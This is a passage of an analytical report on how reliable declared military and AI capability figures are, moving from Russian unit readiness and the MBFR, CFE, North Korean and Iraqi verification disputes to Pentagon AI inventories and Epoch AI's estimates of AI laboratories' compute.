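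Analysts had noticed before the war that Russia was spreading its soldiers thinly to create new divisions and regiments. But Kofman and Lee write that nobody saw the full extent until the war, and that they themselves had thought the force less brittle than it was. Many of the changes were probably less than three years old. Parts of the Russian military also systematically overstated their readiness, so the senior leadership may not have known how bad things were. An outsider who stole the official readiness reports might have been misled too.

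### The count, the plan and the opponent

Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien judge the analysts more harshly in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024). They argue that the expert community grossly overestimated Russia's military, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting and was far too certain about both. In their view, this error led Western governments to expect Ukraine to lose quickly, so they held back weapons before the invasion and hesitated to send advanced ones after it. Enthoven had made a similar complaint about the inflated count of Soviet divisions.

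Their criticism covers more than the number of Russian soldiers. In a passage quoted in the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *How Western intelligence agencies helped Vladimir Putin*, they observe that if professional soldiers with advanced technology always beat motivated opponents, the United States would have done better in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Analysts had also underestimated Ukraine, so even a perfect count of the Russian army would not have fully corrected their comparison of the two sides. A list of brigades did not show Ukraine's willingness to fight or the Afghan army's unwillingness.

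One reply is that no method would have done much better. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) answers Cohen and O'Brien by arguing that how wars start, develop and end is inherently hard to predict. This is a fair defence of experts who gave a wide range of outcomes, but a weaker defence of those who were confident of a quick Russian victory, because unpredictability should have made them less sure.

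Others put more of the blame on Russian intentions and planning. Vladimir Putin assumed that Ukraine would quickly surrender, and kept the plan so secret that commanders had little time to fix the problems they found. The army was designed on the assumption that political leaders would mobilise reservists before a major war. Putin instead called the invasion a "special operation" and sent the army in at peacetime strength. On this view, analysts may have been roughly right about what Russia could do if it mobilised and planned well, but wrong to assume that it would do either.

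Kofman and Lee accept much of this. They call the political assumptions one of the most decisive factors and add that secure communications, air support and coordination also failed for reasons unconnected with manning. But they argue that with more people in reserve, the army could have recovered from a terrible plan. The two explanations also overlap, since many of the soldiers were missing because of the decision not to mobilise. But the shrunken organisation table and the padded reports predated the plan.

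Russia mobilised 300,000 people in the autumn of 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), this closed the manpower gaps and stabilised the front but did not restore the army's ability to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) concluded that the army had adapted to fighting along a largely static front and was probably no longer capable of large-scale manoeuvre. An analyst who had learned from 2022 only that the Russian army was weak would have underestimated its ability to defend a trench line.

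### Units that outlast their ability to fight

A unit can have its full number of soldiers, all real and present, and still have lost much of what made it effective. *The ‘Extinct Volcanoes’ Problem* (2026), a paper by Roger McDermott for the British defence institute RUSI, gives the example of Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who took over the 6th Finnish Rifle Regiment in August 1915, during the Russian army's long retreat. The regiment's returns listed more than 1,600 riflemen with bayonets, hundreds of unarmed soldiers, and exact numbers of telephone operators, scouts and medical staff. They did not record the regiment's exhaustion. It had lost its original machine guns, and nobody could guarantee ammunition for the replacements. Svechin called such formations "extinct volcanoes", still visible on the map although the fire inside had gone out.

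Svechin did not trust the returns, so he walked among his companies and talked to the soldiers to learn which companies had lost their experienced leaders and which could still attack. Outside analysts can rarely do this, and Svechin's account is itself a commander's report on his own regiment. McDermott lists what an assessment should cover, including leadership, cohesion, staff competence and rest, but offers no scale for measuring them.

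Ukraine has tried something similar for its whole army. McDermott describes an audit of its roughly 120 brigades, reported by Jack Watling of the same institute. It found that about 20 suffered disproportionately from poor leadership and sustained underperformance. Some soldiers had also spent up to 200 days in combat areas because their units could not rotate them. One proposal was to break up weak brigades and move their soldiers to better ones, instead of sending the weak brigades more replacements. This would reduce the declared number of brigades but might make the army stronger, and someone comparing annual lists of brigades would see only the decline.

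McDermott cites a study of force expansion by Whisler and Kofman, who found that Russia had raised many more troops but was increasingly unable to turn them into battlefield results, as the quality of the force and its ability to use large formations declined. New recruits can restore a battalion's headcount in weeks, but they don't replace the experienced platoon commanders it has lost.

### The Pentagon's list of its own AI projects

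GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined an inventory of the U.S. Department of Defense's AI activities that the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave Congress in April 2021. The inventory had 685 entries, but the department reported that it was incomplete. It left out all classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance budgets, because software could not yet read the budget documents for those activities. Nobody could estimate how many activities were missing.

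The entries were budget accounts that included some AI work, so 685 was not a count of AI systems. The center also could not identify related projects or total the AI spending, since the budget has no separate line for AI. The department often builds AI into a larger system, such as a weapon, where it is hard to find. GAO surveyed 39 organisations within the department and found no consistent definition of AI and no common way of tracking it. Two offices doing the same work could therefore have reported different numbers in good faith.

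A project's inclusion in the inventory was weak evidence that soldiers could use it. The title of Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) indicates that much of the portfolio was still research. The inventory understated the department's AI effort because it left out secret work, but it could also overstate how much of that AI was usable because it included experiments.

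The department has since acted on most of GAO's recommendations. In 2023 it issued a common vocabulary for AI. It also produced a roadmap for completing the inventory and its budget data. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented, but this does not mean that a complete inventory now exists. By August 2025 the department had still not published its directive setting out each organisation's responsibilities in AI collaboration. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that in October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to settle those responsibilities.

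KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports more than 300 AI projects under way. That is about half the 2021 figure, but it does not show that the department has halved its AI work, because the older figure counted budget accounts and KJZZ does not explain the basis of the newer one. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of the projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use.

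Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office promoting responsible use of AI had three people in February 2026, against an authorised strength of ten. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

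## Declarations under arms-control treaties and what inspection adds

Before a government declares its forces to an adversary under a treaty, the two sides have to agree on what the figures cover. The adversary can then compare the declaration with its own intelligence and, if the treaty allows inspections, send inspectors to count the forces. These checks make lying riskier, but a government can still lower its figures by moving equipment out of the area the treaty covers or by arguing that certain units fall outside the rules.

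### Troop numbers without inspection

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions in central Europe. The West wanted each alliance to reduce to about 700,000 ground troops, so each side's cut depended on how many troops it had at the start.

Brady (1981) reports in *Negotiating European Security* that in November 1973 the West put Pact ground forces in the area at 925,000 and its own at 777,000. The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel. The Western estimate of Pact ground troops for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the Pact had to cut more than 260,000 people by the Western count but 105,000 by its own.

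The disputed Pact troop count also determined whether there was any imbalance to correct. In a briefing, the CIA (1976) put NATO's ground troops in central Europe at 790,000 and the Pact's at 950,000, about 20 percent more. If the Pact had only 805,000, its lead was 2 percent, and its claim that the two sides were already equal was nearly true.

Brady suggests that different counting rules may explain the gap. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone doing a job normally done by ground forces. A joint CIA-DIA memorandum of December 1973, released with the CIA's *Estimates of Soviet Medium and Heavy Tanks in Active Units* (1974), estimated Pact ground forces at 927,000, including 41,600 Polish and Czechoslovak air-defence troops. The total fell to 886,000 when the analysts sorted people by function instead of service.

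Moving people from the army column to the air-defence column does not explain why the overall totals also differed. The memorandum estimated about 1,130,000 Pact ground and air personnel, but the Pact later declared 987,300. Either the Pact left some people out altogether or the American estimate was too high. The analysts believed their totals were within 10 percent of the true number for Soviet forces and within 15 percent for East European forces. If both estimates were too high by the full margin, the true total was about 986,000, almost exactly what the Pact declared. The American evidence therefore made the declared figure unlikely but did not exclude it.

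American estimates had also changed. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of U.S. diplomatic records, quotes a July 1973 memorandum in which two White House advisers complained that their data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just reported that the Soviet Union had 70,000 and possibly 120,000 more ground troops in the area than previously thought. That revision was nearly as large as the difference in troop numbers later disputed with the Pact.

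In 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, and the largest differences were in the Soviet and Polish forces. The West then asked for figures by division. Pact negotiators refused, saying the West was using the dispute to learn how their forces were organised, and the West could not promise that the extra detail would settle it. Both sides updated their data in 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement. Neither alliance could show the other which people it had miscounted, because there were no inspectors to visit a sample of barracks.

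### Two counts of the same armies

To prepare for new talks, NATO published a count of forces across Europe in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact published a rival count in January 1989. The table uses the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

| | Pact forces, NATO's count | Pact forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
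| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 2,213,593 | 3,660,230 |
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Armoured troop carriers | 71,000 | 70,330 | 35,351 | 46,990 |
| Artillery, rocket launchers and mortars | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 44,200 | 11,465 | 18,240 | 18,070 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 10,659 | 3,977 | 11,205 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 | 2,785 | 2,419 | 5,270 |

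The Pact's figures made the tank balance look more even than NATO's did, although the Pact's figure for its own tanks, read alone, would suggest the opposite. The Pact claimed about 8,000 more tanks for itself than NATO had estimated, but it also credited NATO with 14,266 more than NATO claimed, an increase of 87 percent. The Pact's lead in tanks was therefore 3.1 to 1 by NATO's count and 1.9 to 1 by its own.

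Counting rules explain several of the gaps:

- **Tanks.** NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact included lighter ones.
- **Stored weapons.** The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reports that NATO left out land weapons in storage because it could not count those of the Pact. The rule was the same for both sides, but it removed the equipment that the United States kept in European depots for reinforcements.
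- **Artillery.** NATO counted weapons of 100 millimetres and above, and the Pact started at 75 millimetres. NATO had many more weapons between the two sizes.
- **Personnel.** The Pact included navies and air forces, and NATO did not. NATO had about twice as many naval personnel in and around Europe.

American officials complained that the Warsaw Pact had counted U.S. forces with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

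None of these rules explains the gap in the counts of anti-tank weapons. The two alliances almost agreed on how many NATO had, but NATO's estimate for the Pact was nearly four times the number the Pact declared.

Aircraft were even harder to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* gives figures from the Pact's own count that put NATO ahead. Air Force Magazine's *We Say/They Say* (1989), a chart of the two alliances' counts, also gives the Pact's figures, but they put the Pact ahead, with 7,876 combat aircraft to NATO's 7,130. The alliances also disagreed about interceptors, fighters meant to shoot down other aircraft. The Los Angeles Times article reports that the Pact counted only aircraft whose main job was to support ground troops. NATO replied that most interceptors could also carry out ground attacks, and that Soviet interceptor pilots spent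 5 to 10 percent of their training time on them.

The choice of count greatly changed the cuts under negotiation. NATO proposed that both sides reduce their tanks to 95 percent of NATO's existing number. By NATO's figures, the ceiling would be about 15,600, so the Pact would give up 35,900 tanks and NATO 820, a ratio of 44 to 1. By the Pact's figures, the ceiling would be about 29,200 and the ratio 20 to 1.

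Both counts of NATO's forces can be checked against the holdings each country declared in November 1990 under common definitions. A treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists lists these holdings by country. NATO members declared 25,091 tanks. Germany's 7,133 included tanks inherited from East Germany, but the other members' total of 17,958 was still more than NATO had claimed for the whole alliance in 1988, so NATO's published count had left out a substantial number. The Pact's figure of 30,690 was too high by the common definition. NATO members also declared 20,620 artillery pieces of at least 100 millimetres, much closer to NATO's earlier 14,458 than to the Pact's 57,060.

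### The data exchange of November 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) summarises its definitions. A battle tank was a heavily armoured tracked vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes, with a fully rotating turret and a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Artillery had a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. Everything in the five categories counted unless the treaty exempted it, so a state could no longer leave out equipment it considered unimportant.

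The day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books listing their units and equipment. American officials soon told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items short. The Soviet Union had also listed fewer than 1,000 units and sites open to inspection, although its ambassador had mentioned 1,600 in October.

Soviet diplomats explained that the army had withdrawn huge amounts of equipment from Europe. Soviet figures for the treaty area show how quickly the army's holdings there fell.

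| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Decline since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 50% |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 49% |

The army had destroyed, exported or converted some of this equipment, and had sent much of the rest to units and depots east of the Urals, where inspectors had no right to count it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 items in the last months of the negotiations. This was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty.

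The Soviet foreign minister had described the transfers in a letter to his American counterpart five weeks before the exchange. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items in January 1991. American officials had studied Soviet forces for decades, but their estimates had not kept up with the withdrawal, and they had overestimated the missing equipment roughly tenfold.

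A smaller problem was harder to solve. The Soviet Union had reassigned three motorised rifle divisions to its naval infantry and given other army equipment to a new coastal defence force. It argued that the treaty didn't cover naval forces. The two forces together held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Another 1,791 armoured vehicles had gone to the troops who guarded and operated nuclear missiles. With some smaller groups, the disputed total came to 6,289 items. The other 21 signatories all held that land weapons counted whichever service owned them. Nobody disputed that the equipment existed, and much of the disagreement was about which weapons the treaty covered, which inspectors could not have settled by counting.

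The United States and other countries stopped ratifying the treaty until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval and coastal equipment against its limits and to destroy or convert an equal amount elsewhere. It kept the naval units off the list of sites open to routine inspection, but inspectors could still request access through challenge inspections, which covered unlisted sites. The missile troops' vehicles got a separate limit and stayed outside the main total.

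The Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals, including 6,000 tanks, by the end of 1995. Inspectors would not visit, but the Soviet Union would leave the wreckage where satellites could photograph it. Russia inherited the promise and fell behind. In November 1995 a Russian general asked for more time because of the cost, and added that weather and neglect had already made the weapons useless. The other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, on condition that Russia show them tanks with their hatches and engine covers left open to the rain.

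American officials told the Senate committee in 1990 that the treaty would force the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 items. By 1991 the committee expected about 23,000. Analysts who compared only the declared totals for Europe could have mistaken the whole decline for disarmament, when much of the equipment still existed east of the Urals. However, a tank there was far less useful for a surprise attack on western Europe than one in East Germany, so the Soviet ability to launch such an attack did decline.

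### North Korea's plutonium and the limits of a sample

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct by measuring what the state shows them. Checking whether it is complete is harder, because they have to look for signs of things the state has not shown them. North Korea's first nuclear declaration was incorrect and incomplete, but inspectors never found out by how much.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea submitted its initial report in May 1992. Its officials said that in a single operation in 1990, they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods at a plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, notes that this was too little for even a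 crude bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes where workers had handled the purified plutonium. The age of the traces could be measured from the decay of one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. Since plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is roughly

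2^(t/14) − 1

or 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have been about the same age. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The waste gave a second test. Plutonium and the waste from its separation come from the same fuel, so they should contain the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but in the North Korean samples the proportions differed. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match. There had to be undeclared waste to go with the declared plutonium, and undeclared plutonium to go with the declared waste. The samples also indicated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea had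 said.

North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences between fuel rods. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. Blix pointed out that errors in such declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up.

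The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors considered whether North Korea had processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, which might have given it a few tens of grams more than it had declared, or from its larger reactor at Yongbyon, which might have given it several kilograms. Albright gives an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, based on intelligence as well as inspections. He also warns that such estimates may be too high, since nobody wanted to be the one who had underestimated the stock.

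The volume of waste could help narrow the range. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 100 grams would leave 20 cubic metres, and 6 to 13 kilograms would leave 1,200 to 2,600. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores. One was covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The other had a building with soil piled around its lower storey. Two inspectors who visited that building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, thought it had only one storey.

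The IAEA asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the request relied on foreign spying. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concluded that the agency could not confirm that the declaration was correct and complete. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

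The inspectors lost another source of evidence in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor. They had wanted to select fuel rods from known positions and test whether the rods had been in the reactor since it started in 1986, as North Korea claimed. North Korea instead offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell each rod's original position.

The dispute resumed in another form in 2008. NTI's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium* reports that North Korea declared 30.8 kilograms of plutonium when outsiders had expected about 40. The difference could mean that North Korea was hiding plutonium or that the outside estimates were too high.

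### Iraq's missing records

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, many governments made the opposite mistake by treating gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden weapons. The UN Security Council had required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. A new inspection body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began work there in November 2002 under Blix, who had left the IAEA.

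Inspectors can estimate how much of a weapon is unaccounted for by subtraction:

unaccounted for = made or imported − used − destroyed with proof − declared as remaining

The amount unaccounted for includes any hidden stock, anything the state used or destroyed without keeping proof, and any errors in the other figures. Suppose a state's records show that it made 5,000 tonnes of a chemical agent, but it made only 4,500. Even if it can account for all 4,500, the calculation leaves 500 tonnes missing that were never made.

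In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. According to a UN transcript, he warned against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed, but said the possibility could not be excluded. By then his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). They had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq should have declared these, so its declaration was incomplete, but they were weak evidence of a large stockpile.

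The failure to find weapons in Iraq was also evidence, though its strength depended on how inspectors chose the sites. If inspectors search 300 of 1,000 possible hiding places at random, they have a 70 percent chance of missing a stock kept in one place, but about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of finding none of a stock spread over five. Inspectors in Iraq did not choose sites at random, and a government can move weapons before inspectors arrive. Even so, each empty search should have made a large programme spread over many sites less plausible.

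Many governments did not draw that conclusion. In a speech reproduced as *Report by Hans Blix*, Blix acknowledged that intelligence agencies had sources he lacked and were convinced the weapons existed, but he said inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine themselves. Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, told the Council that Iraq was concealing efforts to make more weapons. In a reply carried by ReliefWeb, Iraq argued that no country could conceal such production. This was a poor argument, because North Korea had apparently already hidden part of its plutonium work.

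UNMOVIC withdrew just before the war. In June, Blix told the Council that long lists of items remained unaccounted for, but that this did not justify concluding that they existed (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Because no inspectors were present, Iraq could not later prove what had happened to them.

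Both Iraq and North Korea had failed to satisfy inspectors, but the evidence against them differed. North Korea's samples contradicted its account of what it had done, and photographs showed it covering up places inspectors could have checked. The case against Iraq's accounts rested much more on a lack of proof. An analyst could reasonably blame Iraq for not providing that proof, but should not have counted the missing 1,000 tonnes in an estimate of its arsenal.

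### What remains between the United States and Russia

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had required the two countries to exchange detailed data every six months and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia also left the CFE treaty that November, and NATO members suspended their participation.

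When New START expired, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty obligation to tell the other how many long-range nuclear weapons it had deployed or to let inspectors check. A separate 1988 agreement still provided for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, but these notices do not reveal the size of an arsenal. Both countries can count silos, bomber bases and submarines in satellite photographs, but the photographs do not show how many warheads a missile carries. New START inspectors could check this by choosing a missile and having its front section opened for viewing.

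## AI developers' own compute figures in a common unit

AI developers have no common measure of compute, unlike the signatories of the CFE treaty, who shared one definition of a tank. Each developer publishes a different kind of figure. OpenAI has given the power capacity of the data centres it uses, Google has given the share of its capacity that goes to its cloud business, and Meta has announced the size of particular chip clusters. Until Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, outsiders had to estimate its compute mostly from press reports of its spending and from a rival's memo.

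In September 2026 Epoch AI converted these figures into H100e for five laboratories. The table uses the central estimates from its methodology.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent interval for 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
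| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Spending for 2024, a rival's power estimate for 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its own sites |

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the intervals come from a program that repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a range the analysts find plausible and calculates the result. Each interval covers the middle 90 percent of the results. Some of the input ranges are guesses, so the interval reflects the analysts' beliefs rather than how often such estimates have been right. Outsiders cannot yet check the estimates against the laboratories' own records.

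### OpenAI's gigawatts

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026) that the company's revenue grows in step with its compute. To support this, she gave power figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI takes these as year-end values.

Rounding matters most for the earliest figure. A true value from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts would round to 0.2, so the ninefold growth Friar reported could have been from about sevenfold to thirteenfold. An error of 0.05 gigawatts is less than 3 percent of the 2025 figure.

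Friar did not say whether the figures meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90 percent probability, partly because technology companies quote it more often. If OpenAI meant facility power, its computing equipment drew about 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. The model also allows for some error in OpenAI's total, leaning slightly towards a higher true figure. After these adjustments, the central estimate of IT power is 1.95 gigawatts, with an interval of 1.44 to 2.29.

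Epoch AI then converts power into chips by assuming that nearly all of OpenAI's chips came from Nvidia and that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. In its illustration, Nvidia sells a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that draw 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60 percent of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s.

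The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s. A developer that declares the same number of gigawatts as its rival could have three-quarters more compute.

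Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. A longer delay between sale and use would reduce the number OpenAI could have added in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. Varying the delay alone within that range can move the estimated compute per megawatt from 17 percent below the central value to 16 percent above it. At the central value, Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of OpenAI's newer Nvidia chips and more than 60 percent of their compute.

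The whole fleet averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt, and 1,950 megawatts at that rate gives 1.74 million H100e. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power because the chips improved: in two years, compute grew about seventeenfold and power about ninefold.

OpenAI has not confirmed the chip mix. If it received new chips sooner than Nvidia's other customers, the estimate is too low. Nvidia has told shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services. This supports the assumption that OpenAI relied on Nvidia, but does not indicate the mix of chips.

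The estimate probably also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. This omission matters little for judging what OpenAI can train next, because OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research.

### Checking the gigawatts against spending

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from press reports that it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula is

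H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, for example, Epoch AI estimated spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. Each H100e cost about $17,100 a year, so Anthropic had about 209,000.

The formula uses the rate on one particular day, but companies report annual totals. An analyst has to guess how spending rose during the year, and also what price the company paid under contracts that outsiders have not seen.

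| OpenAI | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two methods differ by 6 percent for 2025. For 2024, the spending method gives a figure 32 percent higher, although the intervals overlap. As a result, the estimated growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025 is 4.5-fold by the power method but only 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and the spending method needs more assumptions.

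The close match for 2025 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI used its spending estimate to help decide how to read the gigawatts, so that estimate is not a fully independent test of the result. Epoch AI said in its May 2026 article that reading the gigawatts as IT power fitted better with the spending estimate. One reason it gives for this reading is that treating them as facility power would produce a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e.

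OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, offer a rough check on the reported spending of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays that costs came to $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That is close to the reported figure, but the match could be partly a coincidence, because OpenAI also rents from other companies and its payments to Microsoft may cover more than compute.

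### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it doesn't publish how many DeepMind uses. Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates DeepMind's share of the rest.

| Step | Central estimate | 90 percent interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimated purchases |
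| Google's own chips (TPUs) | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimated purchases |
| Total owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Sum of the two |
| Operational share | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed delay in installing chips |
| Operational fleet | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million | Total owned × operational share |
| Cloud business's share | 50% | 45–55% | Statement by Google's finance chief |
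| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Mostly judgement |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Mostly judgement |
| DeepMind's overall share | 46% | 32–67% | Calculated from the three shares |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Operational fleet × overall share |

The medians for the two kinds of chips add up to 4.96 million instead of 4.98 million because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians.

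The operational share is low because Google was buying chips so fast. Its owned fleet grew about 3.7-fold in a year, from about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million at the end of 2025. If the growth rate was steady and every chip took three months to install, about 72 percent of the fleet would have been running at the end of 2025. With a six-month delay, the share would have been about 52 percent. So unlike an army manned at 69 percent, which might be badly short of people, a fleet that is 69 percent operational may only be growing quickly.

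Applying one delay to every chip can also mislead. Suppose a company's fleet grows from one million to three million chips in a year, and a third of new chips go into use at once while the rest wait a year. The million older chips and a third of the two million new ones are then running, about 1.67 million in total. Applying the typical delay of one year to every chip would give only one million.

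DeepMind's overall share comes from the cloud business and the rest of Google:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Google's cloud business includes DeepMind's work for companies that use Gemini, and the chips that outsiders rent. The other half includes DeepMind's research, the consumer versions of Gemini, search, advertising and other products.

Google has disclosed only one of the three shares, the cloud share, and it has little effect on the result. Raising it from 45 to 55 percent, with everything else at its central value, lowers DeepMind's compute only from 1.61 to 1.54 million H100e. Raising DeepMind's share of the non-cloud half from 40 to 80 percent increases it from 1.28 to 1.97 million. Google's statement can be taken nearly at face value, although the company did not say whether it was dividing chips, electricity or money. But DeepMind's work falls on both sides of that split,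 so its compute cannot be worked out from the statement.

Epoch AI has some evidence for the larger guess. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mainly shared AI research but includes some legal, staff and charitable costs. It came to about $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. If half of it paid for compute at a little under $1 per H100e-hour, it would cover about a million H100e, or nearly 60 percent of the half outside the cloud business. Epoch AI thinks a million for research alone may be too high, but the consumer versions of Gemini would need compute on top of that.

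SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that about 40 percent of all Google's compute goes to training at DeepMind. Training is separate from the half that goes to cloud, so this would leave only about 10 percent for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and everything else Google does, even though those businesses also use a lot of AI. Either the 40 percent is too high, or the two sources are measuring different things.

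Google gave no breakdown of its compute for the end of 2024. Epoch AI used a range of 25 to 75 percent for DeepMind's share, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### What Meta's statements leave open

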